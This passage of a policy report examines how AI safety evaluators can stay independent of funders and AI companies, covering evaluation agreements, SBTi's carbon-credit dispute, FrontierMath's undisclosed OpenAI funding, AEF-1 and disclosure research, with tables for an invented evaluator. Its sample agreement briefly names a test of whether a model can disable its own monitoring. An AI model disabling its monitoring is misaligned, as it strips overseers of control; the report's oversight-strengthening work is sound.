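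METR's distinction between a claim and the support for it proved useful. METR had also warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Its November assessment, six months later, examined that kind of acceleration.

Anthropic planned to revise the February report in response to METR's review, so METR wrote a second review to match the expected changes. METR published both and recommended that readers use the original review. An agreement should protect this practice, because a company that can revise its report and have a critical review replaced can make its first draft look better than it was.

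### Freedom to criticize

The right to publish one report does not give a group the right to speak about the company in general. Pollution Probe went quiet after its deal with Loblaws, though nothing in the contract is known to have required this. A clause protecting the general right to speak cannot ensure that a group will use it, but it removes one excuse for silence and gives staff something to cite if their managers tell them to keep quiet.

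The clause should cover employees as well as official reports. After METR's assessment appeared, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The assessment itself had called this only plausible. Readers could weigh the two views, which they could not have done if the agreement had required METR's staff to stick to the official text.

### Use of the group's name

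A company can benefit from a respected group's name before the group has found anything. McDonald's could not use EDF's name for promotion, and it had to produce a result before it had much to announce. AI companies tend to announce the evaluator before there are any findings. Anthropic's October post named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and mentioned Hugging Face, with which it was only in "early discussions". The post was fairly precise about each relationship, but a reader could still conclude that all four organizations had checked Anthropic's models.

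Odziemkowska and McDonnell found that a partnership with a respected group can quiet a company's other critics. An agreement should let the company state that an evaluation is taking place, since secrecy would be worse. But it should require the company to say what the evaluator is testing and when the evaluator will report, and to link to the full report whenever it quotes the findings.

### No exclusivity

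An exclusive agreement would keep a group from applying what it has learned at other companies and leave it dependent on a single one. EDF went on to work with hundreds of other companies after McDonald's. METR has run risk assessments with five AI companies, according to its website, so it can compare their practices.

Confidentiality rules can have the same effect as an exclusivity clause. Suppose a company bars anyone who has seen its training data from working on a competitor's models for a year. A large accounting firm could assign someone else, but an evaluator with 14 employees might have only two people who can do the work. Before signing, the evaluator should work out how many staff each restriction would keep from other evaluations, and for how long.

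### Confidentiality

Anthropic says it cannot publicly share information that could help malicious actors, or commercially sensitive information such as details of computing and training. Most evaluators could accept both restrictions. But in the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a much broader category. A better clause would list the protected categories and require the company to say which one justifies each redaction, so that readers know whether a passage was removed for security or commercial reasons.

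The confidentiality clause should exempt the agreement itself. Epoch AI's contract to build FrontierMath at first prevented it from revealing that OpenAI was paying for the work. The deal's existence, its payment terms and the company's redaction rights should be public from the first day.

Redactions should also expire. AI changes so fast that details of how a company trained its models in 2026 may be worth little to a competitor by 2028, but they would still help outsiders judge whether the evaluator's conclusions were correct. Information that could help attackers may need to stay secret for longer.

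Finally, the clause should let the evaluator talk to regulators, courts and legislators. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see METR's full report and subpoena Anthropic for the rest. An evaluator that had promised total secrecy might have to pay lawyers before it could answer questions.

### Exit

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. That is true, and no private agreement can give an evaluator the powers of a bank regulator. A company can usually end the relationship by waiting for the contract to expire. But an agreement can make an early exit damaging to the company's reputation and prevent the company from suppressing completed work.

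The agreement should include an exit clause that lets the evaluator publish what it has found so far and say which side ended the work. Without one, a company could cut off access a week before the evaluator finished, and confidentiality might prevent the evaluator from explaining why it had nothing to publish. The clause should also let the evaluator leave if the company misuses its name or withholds what it promised. Leaving is easiest for a group like EDF, which could end its partnership with McDonald's without losing any income.

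### A sample agreement

Fernhill Evaluations, the invented group with 14 employees, might propose these terms to Company A for a test of an unreleased model. The numbers are only a starting point, and a lawyer would have to turn the terms into a contract.

| Clause | What Fernhill proposes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Fernhill will assess whether the model can disable its own monitoring. It gets twelve weeks with the model, the company's internal test results and 15 staff interviews, and may publish a list of refused requests. |
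| Payment | Company A pays no fee. It delivers $60,000 in credits before work begins and cannot take them back. |
| Company review | Company A has 14 days to point out factual errors and request redactions. Fernhill may publish if it hears nothing by then. |
| Redactions | Company A gives a category for each redaction. Fernhill marks each one and says whether a conclusion depends on it. Commercial redactions expire after 18 months. |
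| Findings | Fernhill alone decides its conclusions, and may conclude that the evidence is insufficient. |
| Criticism | Fernhill and its staff may comment on Company A at any time, using public information. |
| Name | Company A may announce the test, its subject and its dates. It must link to the full report when it quotes any part. |
| Exclusivity | Fernhill may work for any other company, and no employee is barred from other work for more than two months. |
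| Confidentiality | The agreement itself is public. Fernhill may answer regulators, courts and legislators. |
| Exit | Either side may leave with 30 days' notice. Fernhill may publish its findings to date and say who left. |

Company A probably won't accept all of this. Fernhill could settle for fewer interviews or a longer company review and still produce an honest report on a narrower question. It could also accept heavy redactions, as METR did, provided it can tell readers what is missing and how much that matters. It should decline the evaluation if Company A insists on approving the conclusions, because readers couldn't then tell Fernhill's findings from the company's.

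## Governing the organization so that funders cannot steer it

A good agreement can stop a company from rewriting a group's report, but it doesn't help if the group's own board changes the group's position to please a funder. In 2024, staff at the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) feared that their board was doing this. SBTi sets standards for companies' climate targets and certifies the targets that meet them. It already had a conflict-of-interest policy, a technical council and a published procedure for changing its standards, and the dispute tested all three.

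### The dispute over carbon credits

WWF and four other organizations founded SBTi as a joint project. The companies whose targets it has certified make up 41% of the global economy by market value, according to *Governing Climate Credibility* (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026), a review of five climate standard-setters by Oxford Net Zero, a University of Oxford research group.

In 2021 SBTi received a three-year, $18 million grant from the Bezos Earth Fund, through which Amazon founder Jeff Bezos plans to give away $10 billion. The fund and the IKEA Foundation, SBTi's two core funders, together supplied 61% of its funding in 2024, according to Weston in *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group amid fears billionaires*.

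In 2023 SBTi planned to separate standard-setting from certification. It is now a British charity that writes the standards, and its subsidiary, SBTi Services, checks companies' targets for a fee. The split should keep the people who sell certification from deciding how hard it is to get.

The dispute was about carbon credits, or offsets. SBTi's standard did not let companies use them to meet targets for "scope 3" emissions, which come from their suppliers and customers. In January 2024 SBTi said it would revise the standard and add guidance on these emissions. In March the Bezos Earth Fund held a two-day meeting in London on how companies should use credits. The Guardian's *Why climate experts are wary of the Bezos Earth Fund* reports that the guests included leading figures from the credit industry, many of whom had urged SBTi to accept credits.

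On April 9, SBTi's board of trustees announced on its website that SBTi "has decided to extend" the use of carbon credits to scope 3 emissions, and promised draft rules by July (SBTi, 2024). Staff and technical advisers said nobody had consulted them. Dozens of employees signed an internal letter calling for the resignation of the chief executive and of board members, including Iván Duque, a former president of Colombia who held a Bezos fellowship. In *The SBTi Board's statement on carbon credits is not grounded in science* (2024), NewClimate Institute objected that the board had bypassed its own staff, who were still reviewing the evidence on credits.

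Three days later the board added a clarification that no standard had changed and that any change would require research, drafting, public consultation, approval by the technical council and adoption by the board. On April 19, SBTi (2024) called the original statement a "strategic steer" and regretted that it had been "open to misinterpretation". But supporters of credits had read the statement the same way as the critics. ICVCM, a carbon market standards body, had welcomed SBTi's "decision".

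Others shared the board's view of credits. VCMI, which sets standards for how companies use credits, argued that most companies were struggling to meet their scope 3 goals and should fill the gap with high-quality credits after making every reasonable effort to cut emissions. Supporters also said credits could channel billions of dollars into protecting rainforests. VCMI and ICVCM both had an interest in a larger market, and by one projection the change would add at least $19 billion to it. The case against credits was that many do little for the climate, as the record of offset auditing suggests.

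### Did the Bezos Earth Fund influence the board?

The Bezos Earth Fund told The Guardian that it had no part in the board's announcement, that the London meeting was unrelated, and that some SBTi trustees had already supported carbon markets. Juliette de Grandpré, who worked at NewClimate Institute and sat on SBTi's technical advisory group, found it "hard not to see a link" between the meeting and the statement. She was inferring the link from the timing, and she belonged to a group that felt ignored by the board.

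Other parts of the timeline support the fund. SBTi had put scope 3 on its agenda two months before the London meeting and had already asked outsiders for evidence. The fund had made its last payment in November 2023, according to ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative*, so it had no money left to withhold under that grant. SBTi could still have hoped for another grant, but it was willing to upset large companies. In the months around the dispute, it removed Microsoft's and Walmart's net-zero commitments from its list because the companies had not supplied long-term targets.

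The fund had given at least $45 million to carbon market projects, so it was paying for one side of an open debate. The public evidence is at least as consistent with the fund supporting people who already agreed with it as with the fund changing the board's mind. SBTi could have made its board's independence easier to judge by publishing which trustees had ties to the fund and whether they took part in the decision, but none of the board's April statements includes this information.

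The grant was not renewed. Bloomberg Law's *Bezos Earth Fund Cuts Ties With Climate Standards Group, FT Says* (2025) relayed a report that the fund had halted its support after staff complained about its influence, and that some saw the move as a response to President Trump's policies. In e-mc2.gr's copy of Weston's article, SBTi and the fund say the grant ended in 2024 as agreed, and the fund adds that SBTi had not asked for more. Both accounts could be true, because the complaints could have been one reason SBTi did not ask.

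SBTi then became less dependent on donors and more dependent on companies. Donations made up 72.8% of its funding in 2024, but since 2025 most of the charity's money has come from SBTi Services. The 2023 split separated standard-setting from certification, but income from certification now helps fund standard-setting. A stricter standard could therefore reduce both the number of companies that pay for certification and the budget for writing standards. McGivern and colleagues ask how SBTi will manage this tension and who outside the organization will oversee it.

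### Which safeguards worked

The published procedure was probably the most useful safeguard. Critics could name the steps the board seemed to have skipped, and the board could back down by promising to follow them. Staff were the first to object and got a response within days. They also had outside support, including a letter in Nature from 32 academics. A group whose staff object in private, with no written procedure to cite, should expect a slower result.

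The technical council helped because the procedure required its approval. SBTi's technical advisory group could only advise, and SBTi has since disbanded it. The episode did not show whether the council would have resisted the board, because the board backed down before there was a draft to vote on.

The weakest part of SBTi's governance was its board. McGivern and colleagues found that SBTi has no separate body to check that it follows its own procedures, so the trustees must do this. In April 2024, the trustees were accused of skipping the process they would have had to enforce. SBTi also has rules to balance the interests represented on its technical bodies but no such written rule for its board.

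SBTi told The Guardian that it had a conflict-of-interest policy on its website, but the policy did little to reassure anyone because outsiders could not tell how SBTi had applied it to Duque or the fund. SBTi rewrote the public statement in April 2026.

| Topic | December 2023 version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Covered by name | Mentioned only as having their own process |
| Past ties to a company | Staff must declare any from the previous five years | No period given |
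| Projects paid for by companies | SBTi must make all substantive decisions and name the funders | Not mentioned |
| Declarations | In writing, when a tie exists | Every year, and whenever a conflict arises |
| Who manages conflicts | The head of legal or a senior manager | A coordinator at each of seven levels, including the board |

SBTi's 2023 *Conflict of interest statement* made more specific promises that outsiders could hold SBTi to, but the 2026 version sets up a better system for handling conflicts. The 2026 version also defines a perceived conflict as one that an unbiased observer could reasonably suspect, which would probably cover a trustee with a fellowship from a major donor. SBTi has more detailed internal policies, which it showed to the Oxford researchers on request. Some of the promises missing from the 2026 statement may remain in those policies, but the public cannot check.

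SBTi launched the second edition of its net-zero standard in June 2026. It publishes the minutes of its technical council and the council's expert groups, so anyone can compare them with the edition's rules on credits to see whether the revision kept the board's preference.

### What good governance costs and where it is missing

Between October 2025 and June 2026, McGivern and colleagues interviewed staff and read public and internal documents at five organizations: SBTi, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (whose rules companies use to count their emissions), the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the IFRS Foundation (whose sustainability board writes disclosure rules for investors).

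The IKEA Foundation paid for the review and gave guidance throughout. It had also committed $18 million to SBTi until 2026, so it funded both the reviewers and one of the organizations under review. Some reviewers had ties of their own. Kaya Axelsson had signed the Nature letter against SBTi's 2024 statement, and Alexis McGivern sits on a Greenhouse Gas Protocol working group, which the report discloses. These ties do not all favor the same side. The report criticizes SBTi on several points, but its overall tone is friendly, and one of its main recommendations is that foundations pay for better governance, which every organization in the review would welcome.

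| Safeguard | Better examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate committees for fundraising and technical work | All five | A donor did technical work at the Greenhouse Gas Protocol |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | IFRS Foundation and ISO | Most cover a person's finances, not the organization's dependence on a funder |
| Register of interests | IFRS Foundation | GRI has no formal register |
| Limits on job moves | IFRS Foundation | No specific penalties at any of the five |
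| Outside channel for whistleblowers | IFRS Foundation and SBTi | The Greenhouse Gas Protocol relies on its two host organizations' policies |
| Formal review of the board's performance | None stands out | Largely absent |

These organizations mostly had sensible principles but were less consistent about applying them or letting outsiders see the results. McGivern and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of staff time, though their review gives no figures. Staff have to collect declarations, update registers and follow up on complaints, and funders do not always accept this work as a legitimate cost.

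Suppose a full-time governance officer costs roughly $150,000 a year, including overhead. Fernhill Evaluations, the invented group with a $4 million budget, could hire one half-time for $75,000, or just under 2% of its budget. The same half-time post would take 15% of a $500,000 budget, so very small groups would do better to share an officer. The funding also has to continue, because a register soon becomes misleading if nobody updates it.

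### Keeping fundraisers away from findings

A firewall keeps the people who raise money away from decisions about findings or positions. All five organizations in the Oxford review had one on paper. In 2025, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol set up a council where donors could offer general advice, but barred it from dealing directly with the groups that write the Protocol's standards. However, the consulting firm EY, a council member, also helped run a working group on forest carbon. EY appears to have written the memo summarizing the group's discussions for the board that approves standards. The Protocol removed EY's name from the memo's title page, but a footnote still described what "EY understands".

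The review shows that a firewall has to cover contractors as well as donors' seats on committees, although it does not show that EY slanted the memo. If an AI company or its foundation lends staff to a safety group, those staff should not draft or summarize findings that affect the company.

The person behind the firewall also needs the final say on findings. The Sierra Club's board overruled the committee that had rejected the Clorox deal, whereas SBTi's board could not change a standard without its technical council. An AI evaluator should therefore give one technical lead, or a small panel, the power to approve findings, and bar the board from changing them. The executive director could still submit written comments on errors, which the evaluator should keep on file.

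This rule is harder to follow in a small group, where the director often raises the money and knows the technical work best. Fernhill would lose some of its director's expertise when it reports on major donors. It could make up for this by paying an outside expert to read the draft.

An advocacy group cannot so easily take decisions about its positions away from its board, because making them is part of the board's job. But it can publish its main positions and require a written explanation, a period for staff comments and a recorded vote before changing one. SBTi's trustees would have had much less trouble in April if they had announced their view after a process like this. The process is slow, which matters when a bill might pass within a week. The group could let staff apply existing positions to new events immediately and use the full process only when changing a position.

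### Recusal and board seats

Recusal means that someone with a stake in a decision withdraws from it. It takes little effort, and most of the policies in the Oxford review provide for it. ISO, GRI and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol also allow milder measures, such as letting a person join the discussion but not the vote. These make sense when the person has rare knowledge and a minor conflict. For a decision about a major funder, the person should leave the room, because arguing can influence the outcome as much as voting can. The minutes should record who left and why.

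The evidence for recusal is mostly that many organizations have adopted it. McGivern and colleagues studied whether recusal rules existed and how they worked, but did not measure whether the rules changed decisions. Recusal also fails if the whole organization depends on the funder. When two foundations provide 61% of the budget, every trustee has a reason to keep them happy, including trustees who have never met anyone from either foundation. The organization could then ask an outside panel to make the decision, or to publish an opinion before the board votes.

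A small board can also have too few directors who are free to vote. If three of Fernhill's five directors had ties to Company A, only two could vote on a dispute with it. The group should therefore limit such ties when it appoints directors.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol bars employees of any organization that has donated in the past three years from its standards board, and employees of any that has donated in the past 12 months from its steering committee. Former employees of donors must wait two years to join the standards board and one year to join the steering committee. These rules might not cover a fellowship like Duque's, because a fellow may not be an employee. An AI safety group's rules should cover anyone who receives pay, a fellowship or a large grant from the funder.

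In 2003 the Washington Post reported that The Nature Conservancy had sold land to its own trustees and supporters on favorable terms and had lent money to executives. Within weeks the conservancy's board banned loans to employees and land sales to insiders, and it later asked a panel of outside experts to review its governance. These reforms dealt with private benefit more than with funders' influence on policy, and they did not end the conservancy's corporate partnerships. But they show why a flat ban is appealing, since the board no longer has to judge whether a colleague's deal is fair.

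The same approach would suit some AI ties. A group could refuse to hire a director's company, invest in it or accept consulting work from it. Banning every director with a tie to a funder would be too strict for most groups, because the people who understand AI safety best often work, or used to work, for a foundation or an AI company. A workable rule might limit people linked to any one company or major funder to one board seat in five, and bar them from chairing the board or helping to approve findings. An evaluator should also exclude current employees and shareholders of the companies it tests from its board. The one-in-five limit is a judgment, because neither the SBTi case nor the Oxford review supports a particular number.

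### Staff shares and job moves

The environmental record is least helpful on staff shareholdings, because few conservationists owned shares whose price their own reports could affect. The best parallel is the IFRS Foundation. Full-time members of its sustainability board must give up all other jobs and any economic tie that could compromise their independence, and the foundation pays them enough to make this reasonable. An AI evaluator that asks staff to sell shares may also have to pay more to attract them.

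Staff who test a company's models should own no shares in it. Disclosing financial ties, which *Frontier AI Auditing* would require, is not enough, because even a junior tester can decide which results to recheck. Other staff could keep their shares if they declare them and stay out of work on the company. The group should give testers time to sell, since many Anthropic employees cannot yet sell most of their shares, but recusal is the only fair option until a tester can sell.

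Waiting periods address the loyalties and hopes that people carry between jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends them for moves in both directions between companies and auditors. The Oxford review found that practice was weak. SBTi was still considering a 12-month wait for some positions, and the chief executives of SBTi and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol had both come straight from consulting firms. Their experience may have been what the organizations needed, but neither organization had a rule that could settle doubts about the executives' former clients.

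Suppose eight of Fernhill's 14 employees test models, and three of them used to work at Company A. One left Company A six months ago and another 18 months ago, and both still own shares. The third left three years ago and owns none.

| Who may not test Company A's models | Testers excluded | Testers left |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who left the company in the past 12 months | 1 | 7 |
| Anyone who left in the past 24 months | 2 | 6 |
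| Anyone who left in the past five years | 3 | 5 |
| Anyone who owns shares in the company | 2 | 6 |
| Shareholders, and anyone who left in the past 12 months | 2 | 6 |

Because AI testers specialize, losing two of eight could leave too few people for a particular test. If only three people at Fernhill can test whether a model disables its own monitoring, and two of them are the shareholders, one person would have to do the whole test. A 12-month wait combined with a ban on shares seems a fair compromise. It excludes no more people than the ban alone, and the person who left 18 months ago could start work on Company A as soon as they sell their shares. Excluded staff could still explain how the company's systems work, as long as they do not help write the conclusions.

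Moves in the other direction are harder to control. California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor or client. Paying departing staff to wait before taking such a job is expensive for a nonprofit. Six months' pay for a researcher earning $200,000 would cost Fernhill $100,000, or 2.5% of its budget.

The IFRS Foundation has a less demanding rule. Its board members may not arrange their next job while still in office, and in their last three months they must report any conversation about one. The foundation can then take them off the relevant work. An AI safety group could similarly require any employee who starts talking to an AI company about a job to tell one designated person and stop any work related to that company the same day. Staff might hide these talks if they expected punishment, so the group should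 promise confidentiality and treat leaving as normal. Like any rule, this one would not remove the more general hope of a job at an AI company someday.

### Protecting staff who disagree

SBTi's staff got an answer from their board only after calling for resignations. The Sierra Club's New York chapter, by contrast, had to keep quiet about fracking while the club was taking money from the gas industry, and the club's position took years to change. Two cases cannot prove that open dissent made the difference, but staff are often the first to notice drift, so a group that silences them loses an early warning.

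A whistleblowing policy usually covers misconduct such as fraud, so it may not help an employee who thinks a report is too lenient toward a funder. An AI safety group therefore needs to give staff a separate right to disagree about substance. Any employee who worked on a report could add a short signed dissent, which the group would publish with the report. SBTi's technical council already records dissenting views when it cannot reach consensus. For a dispute about the group's direction, staff could write to a director with no ties to the funder, and the board would have to reply in writing within 30 days.

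Dissent can also come from the board. Danny Cullenward resigned from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's standards board in June 2026, partly because joint working groups with ISO kept their members' names secret. He said the membership was "heavily tilted in favor of industry interests". A senior employee at one of the protocol's host organizations resigned in August amid similar concerns about governance. Resigning gets attention, but a critic who resigns can no longer vote. A right to publish a dissent might have persuaded both to stay, though neither has said so.

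Staff also need protection when someone complains about their work. A member of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's forest carbon group formally challenged the expertise and impartiality of scientists in the group. According to press reports, nobody told the scientists about the complaint or gave them a chance to respond while the organization considered it. A company's ally could use a complaint process like this against the evaluator's staff who are most critical of the company. Staff should see the substance of any complaint against them, even if the complainant's name stays secret.

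It is hard to keep a complainant's identity secret in a small field, or in a group of 14 people, who can often guess who complained. Some of The Guardian's sources on the Bezos Earth Fund would not give their names because they feared for their own funding, and AI safety researchers who depend on the same few foundations could have the same fear. SBTi and the IFRS Foundation use an outside service to receive reports, and several AI safety groups could share the cost of one. The service would need someone who can handle confidential information from AI companies, because a dissenting evaluator may not be able to explain the problem without it.

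## Disclosing funding and checking for changes in position

People outside a group can rarely see its recusals or firewalls at work, but they can check who funds it and whether its statements about a funder change after the money arrives. They need both records, because a donor list does not show whether the group has become less critical, and a change in tone is hard to interpret without knowing who was funding the group at the time. Sierra Club members could read what the club said about gas but did not know about the gifts.

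### What a useful disclosure contains

Brendan May, who founded a consultancy and chaired the Rainforest Alliance in Britain, has argued that groups should publish how much each company gave, what the money was for and how they spent it, as well as their decisions to turn companies down. An AI safety group has to disclose more, because much of what it receives is not cash. The table shows what Fernhill Evaluations, the invented group with a $4 million budget, might publish about Company A.

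| Item | Sample entry | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Company A's foundation | Whose money it is, even if the foundation has another name |
| Amount | $600,000 a year, 15% of the budget | How much Fernhill would miss it |
| Purpose | Research on monitoring AI models | Which subjects the funder chose |
| Dates | Agreed in May 2026; half paid in July, half due in January 2027 | Which statements came before and after the money |
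| Conditions | A yearly progress report; no review of findings | What the funder can ask for |
| In-kind support | Credits worth $250,000 a year; two tests of unreleased models | What Fernhill would lose besides money |
| Staff interests | Two employees own shares and do not test Company A's models | Whether people with a stake work on the findings |
| Refused gifts | $200,000 from a Company A executive, refused as a conflict | Whether Fernhill follows its own rules |

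The dates are easy to leave out, but readers need them to compare what Fernhill said before and after the grant. The entry on refused gifts is the most delicate because naming a well-meaning donor could seem unkind and put off others, so Fernhill gives only the type of donor, the amount and the reason for refusing. Many groups publish only their rule on donations. METR, for instance, publishes its ban on donations made or directed by AI company employees, but readers cannot tell whether it has ever received a large offer that the ban would rule out.

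Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators declare their business ties to AI developers in a "Financial Incentive Statement". Each report is the best place for this statement, since readers of a model's test results may never open the evaluator's funding page. Tax filings are a poor substitute. American charities report their large donors to the tax authority, but most can remove the names from the public copy.

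### What WWF and Greenpeace publish

WWF International and many of its national offices publish yearly reports on their corporate partnerships. These usually name each company and give its industry, the type of partnership and the conservation work involved. They give the amount of money as a range, and WWF International's list starts at €25,000 a year. Readers can see that a company is a major partner but not exactly how much it pays. A company that supports several national offices may also appear in several reports, which readers would have to combine to estimate its total.

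WWF publishes a list of the payments it receives from companies. Greenpeace has a published rule against taking money from companies, so it has no such payments to list. Greenpeace's accounts show income only in broad categories, so readers mostly have to trust its screening of large private gifts. Neither group appears to publish a regular list of the gifts it has refused.

WWF's reports are the more useful model for an AI safety group, which will probably have some ties to list, but the group should give exact amounts where it can. Epoch AI already does this for most large donations on its funding page, where it also explains what the restricted ones are for and notes when a donation came through an intermediary. It gives no amount there for a December 2025 grant from Schmidt Sciences or for its work for companies. Leaving out company payments matters more at Epoch AI than it would at most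 groups, because its best-known project began with a funder it did not name.

### The FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. When Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, few people knew that OpenAI had funded it. On December 20, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day. Most people learned of the funding the next month from *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

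More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, and many did not know who was funding it. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email or work on them in common online tools, to prevent leaks. Many assumed that no AI company would see the questions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post that the group had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, but had not done so systematically or named the lab.

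Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI planned to use that set to test models on answers no developer had seen, but it was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said in January that he believed the score was genuine, but that the group could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

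The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing the company's role. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so OpenAI effectively chose when the public found out. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later said the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract only barred Epoch AI from naming the company. In that case, Epoch AI could have told every mathematician that an AI company was sponsoring the work without breaking its agreement.

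Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several people on LessWrong replied that this promise left out much of the danger. A company that can run a hard test whenever it likes can use the scores to choose between designs, and so improve its models without training on the questions. Other companies could not do this with FrontierMath. Some contributors may have wanted to warn the public about AI's progress and might have refused to help one company speed it up. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

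Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or influenced which ones Epoch AI chose. The clearest harm was to the mathematicians, who had no chance to decide whether to take part on those terms. Epoch AI also lost some trust, and a score that might have been sound became harder to believe.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish both. Its funding page now lists three FrontierMath projects for OpenAI, including a data audit in 2026. It also lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve the benchmark, so some of the money now comes from a funder that has no model to test. But the page still omits how much OpenAI paid. One LessWrong user used job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

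The case suggests that a group should also disclose what a funder can see, and that it should tell contributors before the public because they contribute their work and often their names. Before it signs a funding agreement, while it can still turn the money down, a group should secure the right to make both disclosures.

### The AEF-1 standard for AI evaluators

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It sets conditions for an evaluator's access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. It also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes.

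SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people create biological weapons, helped write the AEF-1 standard and has published how it applies the standard. In every public report, SecureBio states whether it received funding for the assessment. This is useful even when it received none, because readers of a report that doesn't mention funding can't tell whether there was none or the evaluator left it out. SecureBio also discloses other relevant conflicts, says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, and promises a dated record of changes to these practices. METR's staff also contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR says its reports disclose any conflicts it could not remove.

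*Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the models. That was eight months before the AEF-1 standard, and no one seems to have repeated the review to see whether reports have improved.

The evaluators also wrote the rules for themselves. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice for the event where the forum planned to release AEF-1, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and other groups that test models. These groups know the practical problems, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* makes the related objection that the groups drafting such standards already have the computing power and model access that the standards assume. An evaluator with fewer resources might fail AEF-1 because of poor access, even if no company had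 any influence over its findings.

An evaluator with only a few ties should find it easy to meet the minimum. It can go further by publishing every item in Fernhill's table. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends maximizing transparency by default, which would mean the evaluator has to justify anything it leaves out.

### Does disclosure correct for bias?

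A disclosure helps readers only if they know how much to discount what they read. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could study the jars up close and suggest a value. Estimators earned money for accuracy. Some advisers also earned money for the estimator's accuracy, but others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In some pairs where the adviser gained from high guesses, the estimator knew about this incentive.

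Conflicted advisers suggested about $20 on average when the conflict was secret and about $24 when the estimator knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than those of estimators who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so once they had given fair warning, and because they expected estimators to discount their advice.

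The experiment left out much of what restrains a real organization. The advisers had no reputation to protect, and the people they misled could not punish them. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that advisers behaved better when disclosure came with the possibility of sanctions. The advisers in the coin experiment also could not turn down the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice, and many who expected to have to disclose a conflict avoided it so they could report having none.

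Experiments on how readers respond to disclosure give mixed results. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less when the summary said that industry had funded it, and the drop was about as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) told some reviewers at a medical journal about authors' conflicts of interest, which hardly changed the reviewers' ratings. So readers may ignore a disclosure, or they may lower their trust in careful and careless evaluators equally.

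None of these experiments involved advocacy groups or AI evaluators. Still, they suggest that disclosure does more good before a group accepts money than after. A group can therefore write the public entry for each gift while it is still deciding whether to accept. If the directors would rather not publish the entry, they have a good reason to refuse the gift. Readers also need something better than a general warning, such as the evaluator's test data or a record of how it has treated other companies.

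### How to look for drift

Drift is easy to miss from inside a group, because each step looks reasonable at the time. The cheapest way to catch it is a dated log of positions, which a group should start before the money arrives. Fernhill's might include these entries:

| Date | Subject | Position | Reason for the change or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Outside tests before a model's release | Compulsory for all large developers | First entry |
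| September 2026 | Outside tests before a model's release | Compulsory only for the most capable models | New figures on what tests cost smaller companies |
| November 2026 | A security failure at Company A | No statement | Nobody free to study it |

The September change could be an honest response to new evidence, or it could have been made to suit Company A. Readers can't tell which from the log, but it records the reason given at the time, before anyone has a motive to improve it. The log includes the November entry because a group under a funder's influence may stop raising certain subjects. One omission is weak evidence of this, but if staff find time to study failures elsewhere and never at Company A, the board should ask why.

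A group will forget to record some of the times it stayed silent, so it also needs a list drawn from an outside source. It could list every serious incident at a large AI company that the press reported in a year and mark the ones it commented on. Sometimes a group will have good reasons to avoid a subject, and it can say so. In its report on four AI companies, METR told readers that it had tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies" on capabilities or safety. Readers who wanted a ranking then knew to look elsewhere and could ask whether the omission suited the companies.

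Changes in language are harder to spot by eye. *Emotional framing of NGO press releases* (Dzhengiz, Barkemeyer and Napolitano, 2021) used software to look for them in 5,880 press releases issued by Conservation International, WWF, Friends of the Earth, Global Witness and Greenpeace from 2002 to 2017. The software compared the words each group used in discussing 225 of the world's largest companies with a dictionary of positive and negative terms, and scored how optimistic the group sounded about business.

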